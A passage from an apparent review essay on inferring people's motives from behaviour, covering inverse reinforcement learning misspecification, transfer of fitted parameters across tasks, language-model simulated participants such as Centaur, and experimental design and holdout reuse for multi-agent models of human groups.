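Most methods for groups treat human error as random. Bergerson (2021) reviewed these methods in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and found that they mainly extend maximum entropy, a close relative of the softmax rule. Bergerson warns that random noise can't represent biases such as loss aversion, which push choices consistently in one direction.

Some errors in the rule are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) considers a modeller with unlimited data on one person acting alone. Suppose the modeller assumes the softmax rule, but the person follows a different rule that still gives every action some chance and makes the best action the most likely. The behaviour that is best under the inferred rewards is then also best under the person's true rewards. If only β is wrong, the inferred rewards also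 rank all possible policies correctly. A modeller who assumes perfect choice has no such protection against any kind of error.

The result about β is consistent with the helping example, where a wrong β gives a wrong α, because Skalse and Abate's guarantee covers only the environment that produced the data. The first three rows of the table all imply that helping is the better choice when the gift is 3. When the gift falls to 2, people with α = 0.67 would rather help and people with α = 0.37 would rather not. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard choice rules can extend the guarantee to every environment where actions have different consequences, even if the modeller has the rule exactly right.

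A wrong discount factor can be much worse than a wrong β. For example, a person might receive 990 on entering a room, lose 10 for each further step inside and lose 1,000 on leaving. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total is exactly zero however long they stay, so a modeller who assumes 0.99 can add any multiple of these payments to the inferred rewards without changing the fit. But if the person's discount factor is really 0.98, a permanent stay would be worth 500, and the inferred rewards would be badly wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that such errors can be very large even when the modeller is only slightly wrong about the discount factor or the consequences of actions.

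They also show that a small difference between assumed and actual behaviour can have a large effect. The softmax rule implies that helping is slightly better than not helping if 51 per cent of people help, and slightly worse if 49 per cent do.

These results show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. The invisible room is possible only if the modeller allows any situation to carry a reward. If the only unknowns are the value of an apple and the weight the agent gives to other people's apples, there may be no way to add such a room. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the rewards in this way, but warn that the true reward function must be among those that remain. The restriction is easier to defend in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the payments, than on a road.

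More realistic choice rules also help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes experiments in which a wrong rule caused large errors in the inferred rewards, and the errors shrank as the rule improved. Observing behaviour in several environments can also narrow the possible rewards. Researchers have tried learning the choice rule and the rewards in separate steps, but they met significant practical difficulties.

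### Inferred motives meet new players

Inferred rewards can fit one group's behaviour perfectly and still produce bad behaviour with a different group. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) shows this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a crossing. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both go straight, they crash and each loses 10.

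In one equilibrium, the first driver always swerves and the second always goes straight. The researchers inferred each driver's rewards separately, treating the other's behaviour as fixed. The first driver's inferred rewards were 0.26 for swerving and −0.25 for going straight, whatever the other did. The second driver's were nearly the reverse. According to these rewards, one driver likes swerving and the other likes going straight, so the inferred game is cooperative. The rewards reproduce the observed behaviour exactly, but two copies of the second driver would crash every time.

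The drivers never faced an opponent who did anything else, so the data contained no information about how they would respond to one. Observing the same driver with opponents who behave differently would supply it, and changing partners helps in the kitchen for the same reason. The other remedy is to fix the form of the payoff in advance. Fu and colleagues tested this in simulated auctions with four bidders, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. They inferred one bidder's rewards, lowered what the three rivals thought the item was worth, and let everyone except the clone adapt to the new auction.

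| How the bidder was modelled | Average payoff, original rivals | Average payoff, new rivals |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Clone of the original bidding | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Neural network reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Known payoff form, unknown valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The neural network could represent many different rewards, but it did no better than the clone against new rivals, so inferring motives doesn't guarantee better predictions than copying behaviour. The last model had a built-in rule that a winning bidder gains the item's value minus the price. It only had to infer that value, and it earned almost as much as a bidder with the true rewards. The rule exactly matched what the simulated bidders wanted, but a real bidder may also enjoy winning or resent losing to a particular rival, and a single valuation can't represent either.

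### People who are still learning

The methods so far treat a person's way of choosing as fixed, but participants in an experiment are often still learning the game. Suppose participants in the helping game choose at random in the first half of the rounds, then help 74 per cent of the time in the second half, once they understand the payoffs. The overall rate of helping is 62 per cent, so with β = 1 a modeller would again estimate α at 0.5, whereas the later rounds alone would give 0.68.

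Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer about the preferences of someone who is still learning. Their results are mathematical, with no human data, and depend on how the person learns. A no-regret learner's average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. An observer can learn which action is best for such a person but can't be sure of learning anything more. For example, if someone presses the same button from the first round, the record would be the same whether they find the other buttons almost as good or completely worthless.

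A person who keeps making mistakes can reveal more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a learner who follows the softmax rule at every step, using estimates of the rewards that gradually become accurate. The observer can then pool all the choices so far and calculate the difference between two rewards as

R(a) − R(b) = ln(share of choices for a / share for b)/β.

The early choices distort this, but the distortion fades as the record grows. If the learner's estimates improve at a typical rate, the observer's average error falls roughly with the square root of the number of choices. The method requires a known β and a long record in which the person has tried every action, but most experiments are short. In the example above, half the rounds came from beginners, so pooling gave the wrong α. Discarding the early rounds would help, as would letting people practise until their choices settle.

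Groups are harder to analyse because the proofs cover one learner in an environment whose rules stay the same. When several people learn together, someone may start helping more because they have understood the payoffs, or because their partner has become more helpful. An observer could separate these explanations by pairing beginners with a programmed partner whose behaviour never changes, so that any change over the rounds would come from the beginner.

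## Predicting behaviour in tasks not used for fitting

How hard it is to predict people in a new task depends on how much has changed since the fitting. The helping experiment, where people can pay 1 to give a partner 3, can show four grades of novelty:

- New people: another hundred volunteers get the same offer.
- New payoffs: the gift shrinks to 2.
- New rules: the partner can now refuse the gift, or pay to punish someone who doesn't help.
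- A new environment: the same people share a kitchen, where helping means carrying onions at the right moment.

The grade also depends on what the fitting data contained. The flower-game clones had learned from many sharing rules, so a new rule was a smaller step for them than it would be for clones that had seen only one. Whether the researchers made their prediction before seeing the test data also matters, because a modeller who knows the results can adjust the model towards them without noticing.

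The table applies these distinctions to the earlier cases, apart from those that used only simulated agents.

| Case | Fitted to people | Modeller assumed | Hardest test against people | Prediction before the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu search | Speed of looking, memory, side vision | Goals | Same people and task, other measurements | No |
| Chess | Values of positions, search budgets | Way of searching | Same game | No |
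| Simulated crossing and driving | Rewards, depth of foresight | Four possible depths | Same people, new layouts and traffic | No |
| Virtual-reality navigation | Rewards, discount factors | Form of planning | New people and environments | Unclear |
| Clean Up | Nothing | Social rewards and their strength | An effect people had already shown | No |
| Supply, production and forecasting games | Average and spread of reasoning cost | People want only money | Other half of the same data | No |
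| Zebra crossing | Limits on sight and movement | Rewards | Same 34 encounters | No |
| Lane merging | Rewards | How drivers reason about each other | 15 more merges | No |
| Precision in traffic | One value of β | Rewards | Recordings from other cities | No |
| Anchored self-play driving | A clone | A reward for arriving | New recorded scenes | No |
| Diplomacy | A clone | Players want a high score | New people, same game | No, it tested skill |
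| Voting on sharing rules | A clone, and a rule for votes | What voters compare | New people, new rule | Yes |
| Flower game | A clone | Nothing about motives | New people, new rule | Yes, for the simple rule |

Only the studies in the last two rows combine new people, a new rule and a prediction made in advance, and their agents mainly copied what people did. No study in the table estimated people's motives and limits, trained agents together and then predicted behaviour in a new task before anyone played it, so evidence on whether fitted values carry over to new tasks has to come from simpler settings.

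### Theories and flexible methods across 44 groups

Economists often expect a model with some theory in it to transfer better than a flexible method that only fits the data. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested this on answers from 44 groups of participants in 14 published papers. Each participant saw gambles with two possible prizes and stated each gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that seemed just as good.

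The researchers compared two theories with two machine-learning methods. Their version of expected utility theory has one adjustable number, for how quickly extra money loses its value to a person. Cumulative prospect theory, which also allows for people distorting probabilities, has up to four. The machine-learning methods, a random forest and a kernel regression, can fit almost any pattern linking the prizes and probabilities to the answers.

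When the researchers fitted and tested within one group, both machine-learning methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but the margin was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's. They then fitted each method to one group and predicted another. To make the results comparable, they divided each error by the smallest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the second group. The middle 90 per cent of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest, so the random forest did as well as the theory in the easiest cases but far worse in the hardest ones.

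Most of this difference was due to the new gambles rather than the new people. Thirty of the groups came from a study in 30 countries, and nearly all of these groups were asked about the same 27 gambles. Among them, theories and flexible methods had almost identical transfer errors.

Andrews and colleagues give an example that explains why. Suppose people say that an even chance of winning $10 or nothing is worth $3 to them. A decision tree trained on that one answer predicts $3 for every gamble. In expected utility theory, the same answer can be used to estimate how cautious people are. For a gamble that pays $20 a tenth of the time and $10 otherwise, the theory predicts just under $11, whereas the tree predicts $3 even though the gamble always pays at least $10.

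The flexible methods came closer to the theories when the researchers fitted them to three groups instead of one, which supports training clones on many versions of a task. Tuning them by cross-validation within one group made them transfer worse than leaving their settings alone. Evans and Ganesh chose their trading agents' settings by cross-validation within each game, so the agents' low errors are little evidence of how they would do in another game.

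The study gives some support for treating attitudes to risk as roughly shared across populations, since parameter values fitted to one group usually predicted another group's behaviour tolerably well. It can't show that an individual's parameter values are stable, because it compared groups rather than following each person from one task to another. Researchers had also spent decades refining prospect theory on gambles like these, an advantage that a model of Clean Up would lack.

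### The same people in three learning tasks

In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) had the same 291 people, aged 8 to 30, complete three tasks that involved learning from feedback, all in a single session. In the first, participants learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, and the feedback was sometimes misleading. In the second, they looked for a coin in one of two boxes, and the correct box changed without warning. In the third, they learned which of three buttons went with each of several pictures, and the feedback was always accurate.

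For each task, the researchers compared many models and used the one that described behaviour best. All three chosen models include a learning rate, which is the fraction of the gap between expected and actual reward that a player closes when updating their expectation. They also include a measure of noise in players' choices, which in the first two tasks is 1/β, where β is precision.

| Average fitted value | Butterflies | Boxes | Buttons |
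|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate after a reward | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Learning rate after no reward | fixed at 0 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Noise (1/β) | 0.095 | 0.33 | different measure |

The values differed more between tasks than between people doing the same task. The noise figures correspond to a β of about 10.5 in the butterfly task and 3 in the box task. If one option is better by 0.2, people choose it about 89 per cent of the time with the butterfly value and about 65 per cent with the box value. A modeller who used the butterfly value for the box task would therefore predict much more consistent choices than people made.

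A trait could still show up in people's ranking if those who are noisiest in one task are also among the noisiest in another. There was some evidence of this. After adjusting for age, noise with the butterflies predicted noise with the boxes (a coefficient of 0.28) and with the buttons (0.19). For the learning rate after a reward, the corresponding coefficients were 0.13 and 0.23. But between boxes and buttons, the two tasks with least in common, neither measure in one task predicted the same measure in the other (0.04 and −0.07). The learning rate after no reward changed with age in opposite ways, as it was lowest at around 13 to 15 with the boxes but rose until early adulthood with the buttons.

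Inaccurate estimates could also make people look inconsistent across tasks when they are not. To check this, Eckstein and colleagues simulated players who used the same parameter values in all three tasks, and fitted them in the same way. They detected the agreement between tasks in every case. For most parameters and pairs of tasks, people's estimates agreed significantly less than those of the simulated players.

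The fitted values vary with what each task rewards. For example, fast learning helps when the correct box keeps moving, and people learned fastest in that task. People may adjust how they learn to suit the task, or the models may leave something out and the fitted values may shift to compensate. In *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, Nassar and Gold (2013) used simulated data to show that an incomplete model can pass the standard checks of fit and still give biased estimates. In the menu-search study, adding memory to the model changed the estimated look duration, which is a mild version of the same problem.

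Either way, a learning rate or a β fitted in one task is unlikely to be a stable trait. If people adapt to the task, it would be better to carry over a more basic parameter, like the visual noise in the traffic models, and let training in the new task determine the rest. No study has tested whether this predicts people's behaviour better. The three tasks also involved no other players, so we can't tell from them whether concern for others is more stable.

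### What past behaviour leaves open

A person whose motives and limits never changed could still be hard to predict, because their behaviour in one environment reveals only part of what they believe about another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much it reveals. The paper is about AI systems, but its argument applies to any agent that acts on a causal model of the world.

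The assumptions make the observer's task easy in most respects. The observer knows what the agent wants, and the agent always takes the action it expects to be best. The agent also has correct beliefs about what its actions do in the environment where the observer has watched it. The question is which actions the observer can rule out once the environment changes.

In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B. For the two-fifths of patients with healthy blood pressure, A works half the time and B always works. For everyone else, each works a third of the time. The system now has to treat patients who all take a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy.

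B looks like the obvious choice. But the records show how B works in people whose blood pressure was already healthy, and these people may differ in other ways from the 60 per cent who need the drug. The system could believe either of the following:

| | A works for | B works for | System chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First belief | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second belief | 80% | 40% | A |

Both beliefs fit the records exactly, so watching the system treat the original patients could never show which one it holds. Bellot and colleagues use the same idea in their proof. Whenever the observed behaviour fails to meet a certain condition, they can construct two models of the world that fit all the observations but lead to different choices.

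In this example, B is ahead by 50 percentage points among the 40 per cent of patients with healthy blood pressure, which adds 20 points to its overall lead. The other 60 per cent of patients could add anything from −60 to +60 points. B's overall lead therefore lies between −40 and +80 points, so the observer can't tell which treatment the system would choose. If 90 per cent of patients had started with healthy blood pressure and the success rates were the same, the lead would lie between 35 and 55 points, and the observer could be sure that the system would choose B.

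Watching the agent in more environments narrows the range. If the agent's beliefs about the original environment may be slightly wrong, the range widens, to between −55 and +88 points in one version of the example. If the agent knows that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any action.

These are worst-case limits, and a scientist would normally add assumptions. If the system assumes that healthy blood pressure has the same effect whatever caused it, B is clearly better. The corresponding assumption in a game, which Lucas insisted on, is that players understand the new rule as the experimenter does.

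Practice should make that assumption safer, because people who have seen what their actions do in the new game should have roughly correct beliefs about it. Most of this ambiguity then disappears. This is another reason to compare trained MARL agents with experienced players.

### Language models that have read about people

Language models could avoid some of these problems because they were trained on a great deal of writing about how people behave. *General Social Agents* is the most ambitious test of whether this helps in new tasks. Manning and Horton wrote prompts based on a theory of strategic reasoning and tested them on games that nobody had played.

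In one study, researchers used a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels. Each gets what they request, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Most people ask for 17, 18 or 19. Without special instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87 per cent of trials. The researchers then wrote ten prompts, most of which described people who reason different numbers of steps ahead, and weighted them so that the mixture matched the choices of 108 students. They tested the mixture on two variants of the game. The gap between its choices and people's was 71 per cent smaller than for GPT-4o alone on one variant and 84 per cent smaller on the other.

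They also tried prompts with no theory behind them. A set that told the model always to pick a particular number could match the students perfectly, but it did worse than GPT-4o alone on both variants. Prompts based on historical figures fitted badly even in the original game, where the best mixture gave Julius Caesar a weight of 89 per cent.

For the main test, the researchers defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. They drew 1,500 at random, recorded the agents' choices and publicly registered the plan before collecting human data. After exclusions, 4,249 people had each played one of 1,490 games. The table compares the probabilities that the prompted agents and each rival assigned to people's choices.

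| Rival | Advantage of the prompted agents |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without special instructions | 1.54 times |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 times |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 times |
| Every option equally likely | 1.22 times |

This test is harder than any in the earlier table because the people and rules were new, the prediction came first, and the games were drawn at random, so the researchers could not pick favourable ones. The agents' most likely choice matched people's choices 24 per cent of the time, compared with about 9 per cent for picking at random.

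But in the last row of the table, guessing evenly was the strongest baseline. It predicted people better than the cognitive hierarchy model, the Nash equilibrium or GPT-4o alone, so those three were easy to beat. The comparison with the cognitive hierarchy model was also the only one the researchers hadn't registered in advance, and they took the model's single setting from earlier literature. Fitting that model to the 108 students would have made the comparison fairer. Each person also made just one choice, so the test doesn't measure behaviour that develops over many rounds.

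### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1, an open language model, on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts a person's next choice well, and they proposed using it as a simulated participant to try out new experiments.

Accurately predicting a person's next choice is limited evidence for a model, because a model can do this without reproducing the person's behaviour. Suppose someone chooses the left option 53 times, notices that it has stopped giving rewards, and then chooses the right option 47 times. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices. But a simulated agent that follows this rule using its own previous choices, rather than the person's, never switches.

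*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur for this weakness. In one task, the better of two options gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the two swap after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the choices of a standard learning model better than the original Llama did. But when it made its own choices, it adapted to the swap less clearly than Llama, and in some runs it never adapted. In a second task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model did, but its own choices didn't show this pattern. In a card-sorting test that wasn't part of its training, Centaur did worse than a specialised model both at predicting people's choices and at behaving like them.

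Other critics object to Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a model of behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mechanism, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs can't show that the process behind them is human. A model could predict people well without a human-like process, but if it proposes no mechanism, a modeller can't identify a part of it that should stay the same when the task changes.

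*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) recommends using models like Centaur to generate data, as long as researchers keep checking them against new human data. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents built theories from experiments with 25 simulated Centaur participants each, and the researchers then tested the theories on ten held-out human experiments. The paper concludes that such theories can generalise to people. Centaur may therefore be useful for finding hypotheses even if its own behaviour isn't reliable enough to replace participants.

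Centaur's problem with playing alone is more serious for the loop. Agents in a new environment have no human history to correct them after each choice, so every mistake affects the situation they face next and, in a group, the situations other agents face.

### Groups are harder than individuals

Language models have done well at reproducing the results of experiments on individuals. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) cites a study in which they reproduced about 75 per cent of 156 psychology and management experiments. According to the paper, it is unclear how well they perform when each person's best choice depends on what others do.

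Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave 11 language models the tasks from nine experiments on business decisions, such as ordering stock and bidding in auctions, and checked whether each model reproduced the human effect. In the five experiments with one decision-maker at a time, the models succeeded in 37 of 55 attempts. In the four with several interacting people, they succeeded in 17 of 44. Ten of those 17 successes came from a single experiment.

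None of the models reproduced the results of an experiment about queues. Four customers decide in turn whether to buy a product, and each purchase makes the wait longer for the next customer. If some customers know how good the product is, a long queue is a sign that it's good and an empty shop is a sign that it's bad. When informed customers might be present, GPT-4 became much less likely to buy after a short wait, as the theory predicts, but it didn't treat a long queue as a good sign. Qwen-32B did the reverse. With the smallest Llama model, the informed customers made the right choice only 39 per cent of the time, so the others could learn very little from their purchases.

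Zhang and colleagues found similar problems in the other group experiments. Errors by the player in one role lead other players, who would otherwise have behaved sensibly, to make errors too. An average over individuals can hide this, so a test of a simulated group should examine each role separately. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) proposes checking both the group's decision and how much its members disagree. Its simulated participants reproduced the pattern of human effects in all three of its foreign policy experiments on individuals.

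The business study used models that were old by late 2026, and none of them reasoned at length before answering. Newer models may do better, but Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CogArena*, found that recent models still struggle with experiments presented as people see them, in a web browser with pictures, buttons and time limits. They ran four models through ten experiments, ten times each. The models left many sessions unfinished, and in the rest they reproduced some well-known human patterns but missed others. A long group game like Clean Up would probably be even harder.

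### What a trained group would have to beat

Training a group of agents takes a lot of compute, so a MARL model should predict people's behaviour better than methods that need less. The first of these methods is uniform guessing, which gives every option the same probability. The games in *General Social Agents* show that it can predict surprisingly well.

The next baseline is to predict no change. If 62 per cent of people help when the gift is 3, this baseline predicts 62 per cent when the gift is 2, whereas the model with α = 0.5 and β = 1 predicts 50. If 58 per cent then help, the model has the direction right but is off by 8 points, while the baseline is off by 4. Something similar happened in Clean Up, where making players identifiable raised the agents' points by about three times the percentage it did for people. A prediction of no effect would have been closer. The comparison is a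 little unfair because agents and people played under different rules, but it shows why predicting the right direction isn't enough.

A simple theory fitted to the same data is a stronger baseline. This could be a quantal response equilibrium for a small game, or a level-k model for a road. Where people have already played many versions of a task, a clone trained on all of them is probably the hardest baseline to beat, given how well clones predicted behaviour in the flower game. A language model with theory-based prompts is also easy to try in any task that a researcher can describe in words.

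A fair test also needs a measure of human consistency, because a model should not have to predict people better than other people do. Zhang and colleagues had results from different laboratories for the same experiments, and used the average distance between pairs of human samples as their benchmark. In the money-request games, the students' original choices imperfectly predicted those of a new online sample, and in two of the new games the prompted agents predicted the new sample's choices better than the students' choices did.

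The benchmark is imprecise for groups because each group counts as only one observation. In the flower game, 65 per cent of the 40 groups under the first planner kept the field alive. A second set of 40 groups could easily differ by 10 percentage points by chance, so an experiment of this size couldn't distinguish a model that is off by 5 points from one that is exactly right. People may also behave differently when they play again, as they did over three games in the flower study. Researchers would need to measure this separately by inviting some groups back.

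MARL has the best chance of predicting better than other methods in long games with several people and no recorded play to copy, because those methods have the most trouble there. The version of Clean Up with five fenced plots along the river would be a good test. Researchers could fit the agents' social rewards to the ordinary game, retrain the agents on the fenced map and publish a forecast of how often groups will divide up the river. They could publish forecasts from a behavioural clone, a language model and the no-change rule at the same time, and then let people practise on the fenced map before counting the results.

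## Repeating the loop without fooling oneself

Repeating the loop lets researchers learn from each mismatch between agents and people. It also gives them more chances to mistake luck for progress, because they can't fairly test a revision on the data that shaped it.

### Choosing the experiment that separates the rivals

Several explanations usually remain after a round of the loop, so the next experiment should be one where they predict different results. To help choose that experiment, optimal experimental design estimates in advance how much each possible experiment would reduce the modeller's uncertainty.

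Suppose two explanations of the helping game remain and seem equally likely. In one, people have α = 0.5 and β = 1, and in the other, α = 0.37 and β = 5. The information expected from one participant is

I = H((p₁ + p₂)/2) − (H(p₁) + H(p₂))/2,

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of helping under the two explanations, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer. The result is in bits, and a value of 1 would mean that a single answer settles the question.

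| Offer | α = 0.5, β = 1 | α = 0.37, β = 5 | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift 3, cost 1 | 62% | 62% | 0 |
| Gift 2, cost 1 | 50% | 21% | 0.07 |
| Gift 3, cost 2 | 38% | 1% | 0.19 |

The modeller would learn nothing from repeating the original offer, and would learn nearly three times as much per participant from raising the cost as from shrinking the gift.

With trained agents there is no formula for p₁ and p₂, so the modeller has to simulate them. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Simulator Models of Cognition* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2021) used machine learning to do this for bandit tasks, in which people repeatedly choose between options with unknown rewards. In simulations, its designs were better than the usual ones at telling models apart and estimating parameters. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023) extends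 the method to any model that can produce simulated data. Its authors knew of no earlier study that had used designs of this kind in a real experiment.

The main obstacle to repeating the loop with groups of agents is the amount of computation needed. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* notes that estimating a design's value by simulation gives noisy results and often takes a lot of computation. It reduces the number of designs to try by fitting a statistical model to the results so far, much as the menu-search study did with parameter values. Even so, comparing two motives on 20 possible maps of Clean Up would take 200 training runs, with five for each motive on each map.

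*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a way to choose whole environments in which to watch someone act. Suppose a person in a maze wants to reach any of three goals while avoiding lava. If the maze never changes, the person always walks to the nearest goal, and watching them doesn't reveal the other two. An experimenter can reveal those by blocking the way to the nearest goal.

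To decide what to block, the researchers take the reward functions R that still seem plausible and calculate the regret of a policy π in an environment T:

regret(T, π) = average over R of [best possible value in T − value of π in T].

For each environment, the method finds the policy with the lowest regret, then picks the environment where this lowest regret is highest. This is the environment where acting on the best current guess would fall furthest short of the best possible result. A maze with no way out scores zero, because no policy could do any better there. After three mazes chosen this way, with two walks through each, the method had found all three goals and most of the lava. Three random mazes were not enough to find all the goals, and some random mazes were impossible to solve.

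A larger test used a maze with continuous movement and 50 recorded paths. The researchers trained new agents on the inferred rewards and scored them in ten unfamiliar mazes, where 0 matched random movement and 100 matched an expert. The agents scored 71 when the method chose the environments, 53 when they were chosen at random, and 52 when all 50 paths came from one environment. In three other tasks, which involved controlling simulated bodies, chosen environments did better than random ones on unfamiliar tests only once. In the other two, most of the benefit came from varying the environments. The demonstrations came from simulated experts, so choosing environments might help less with real people, who make mistakes.

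### Finding faults that aren't noise

A good design still needs a theory to test, and researchers often improve a theory by looking at its worst predictions. With a large dataset, this can send them after flukes. If y is the observed behaviour, f the true average and g the theory's prediction, then

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Among thousands of questions, the largest gaps between y and g will tend to be those where the noise happened to be large.

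Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, propose comparing the theory with a flexible model, such as a neural network, instead of with the raw data. The flexible model learns from all the questions at once, so it smooths out much of the noise. If 20 people answer each question and are evenly divided, the observed percentage has a standard error of about 11 points. A network that is typically off by 5 points would be a better guide to the theory's faults, provided its errors are unrelated to the theory's, because the comparison hides any mistake they share.

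Agrawal and colleagues applied the method to about 15 million answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should kill. Their theory gave each character a value, subtracted penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, and turned the totals into choice probabilities with the softmax rule. Its largest error was in a dilemma where 99.4 per cent of 649 people appeared to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. The theory predicted 11.5 per cent and the network 16.8 per cent. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 per cent of people made that choice, so Agrawal and colleagues treated the odd result as noise. Sampling noise with 649 people would be only a point or two, so a recording fault seems more likely.

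The largest gaps between the theory's predictions and the network's were more useful, because they showed that people save a human over an animal even if the human is crossing illegally and the car has to swerve. The researchers added a rule for this, looked for the next group of errors, and repeated the process four times. The theory's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 76.8 per cent, which matched the network's. A person could still read every term in the theory.

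They then tested three of these patterns on new participants in preregistered experiments, publicly recording their predictions before collecting the data. They predicted that people would save criminals over dogs less often than they save other humans over dogs, and all 18 comparisons agreed. They also predicted that an illegal crossing would count less against children alone than against children with an adult. Three of the four predicted differences appeared, and seven of the eight comparisons with no predicted difference showed none. All eight predictions about the third pattern, which concerned pedestrians with no crossing signal, were correct. These results strongly confirm the patterns, although the new participants faced the same kind of dilemma as the original ones.

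Group experiments rarely have enough data for this. In the Moral Machine study, the network predicted worse than the theories when the dataset was small, and Agrawal and colleagues trusted the network only once it predicted better than the theories. The flower game is probably the best candidate, since its clones were trained on 990 games. Researchers could fit agents with explicit motives to the same games and look for the situations where the agents and the clones behave most differently.

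### Twenty useless motives

Each revision of the agents is also a bet that some new term will help. Suppose a modeller tries 20 reward terms that have nothing to do with people's behaviour, and tests each on independent data at the 5 per cent level. The chance that at least one looks helpful is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If the modeller writes down all 20 terms beforehand, they can test each at the 0.25 per cent significance level. This brings the overall chance of a false discovery back to about 5 per cent, but makes real effects harder to detect.

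Each time round the loop, the modeller chooses a new term after seeing how the last one did. If the modeller tests every version on the same held-out data, the agents are gradually fitted to those data too, even without being trained on them. Suppose 20 versions of the agents would each correctly predict 60 per cent of new choices, and the modeller scores them all on the same 100 held-out choices. If the versions' errors were independent, the best would appear to predict about 69 per cent. The exaggeration would be smaller if the versions made similar predictions.

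In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how much reusing held-out data can inflate apparent accuracy. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss, and used half for training and half as held-out data. A simulated analyst kept only attributes that were related to the label in the same direction in both halves, then predicted each label by a vote among the 500 most strongly related. The predictions were right more than 63 per cent of the time in the held-out half, but only half the time on new records. Cross-validation wouldn't have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and to test the result.

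Their solution, Thresholdout, is an algorithm that stands between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm calculates its score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two scores are close, the algorithm reports the training score. The analyst learns only that the held-out data agree. In the experiment, "close" meant within about 0.04, with a little random noise added to the limit.
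3. If the scores differ by more, the algorithm reports the held-out score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering and the analyst needs new data.

The algorithm reveals so little about the held-out data that the analyst can't easily tune a model to its quirks. In the coin-toss experiment, the algorithm removed nearly all the false accuracy. When some attributes did predict the label, the analyst still found a good model.

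By the paper's formula, Thresholdout's mathematical guarantee needs about 1.1 million independent records for 20 checks to all be accurate to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, even with a budget of one. By a standard calculation, a fresh set of about 334 records for each check would give the same assurance with fewer than 7,000 in total. Thresholdout is therefore useful mainly when there are a great many checks, or when researchers accept less than the full guarantee, as Dwork and colleagues did in their experiments. In Clean Up, where a whole group of five people is one independent observation, fresh groups are the more realistic choice. Thresholdout also assumes that all the data come from the same source, so it can't show whether a model will work in a new task.

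### Data that depend on the model

An experiment chosen to separate two explanations can fail to reveal a fault they share. Suppose people in the helping game don't care about the partner's gain, but get enjoyment worth 1.5 from helping, with β = 1. A modeller who considers only the two explanations in the first table would raise the cost to 2, because that offer has the highest score. People would then help 38 per cent of the time, as the model with α = 0.5 predicts, and the modeller would take this as confirmation. In the lower-scoring experiment with a smaller gift, 62 per cent of people would help while the model predicts 50 per cent, which would have exposed the mistake.

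Choosing some experiments at random protects against this. It wastes some participants on offers where the known rival models make the same predictions, but the results may point to a model nobody has considered. *General Social Agents* similarly drew its test games at random from a large family. Random experiments also show how well a model does across the whole range of tasks, which its score on specially chosen tasks can't.

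Another risk is treating simulated answers as if they were real data. Suppose that when the gift is 2, half of people help, but a clone trained on the original offer still predicts 62 per cent. If the modeller collects 100 real answers and adds 900 from the clone to save money, the combined rate will be about 61 per cent. The apparent standard error will also fall from 5 points to about 1.5, so the next model will be wrong but look precise. If that model then generates the data for another round, the mistake will be very hard to see.

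Centaur sometimes failed to adapt when the better option changed. A modeller who fitted a theory to its choices could easily mistake this failure for a human trait. Modellers should therefore keep simulated answers separate from people's and never count the simulated ones as evidence.

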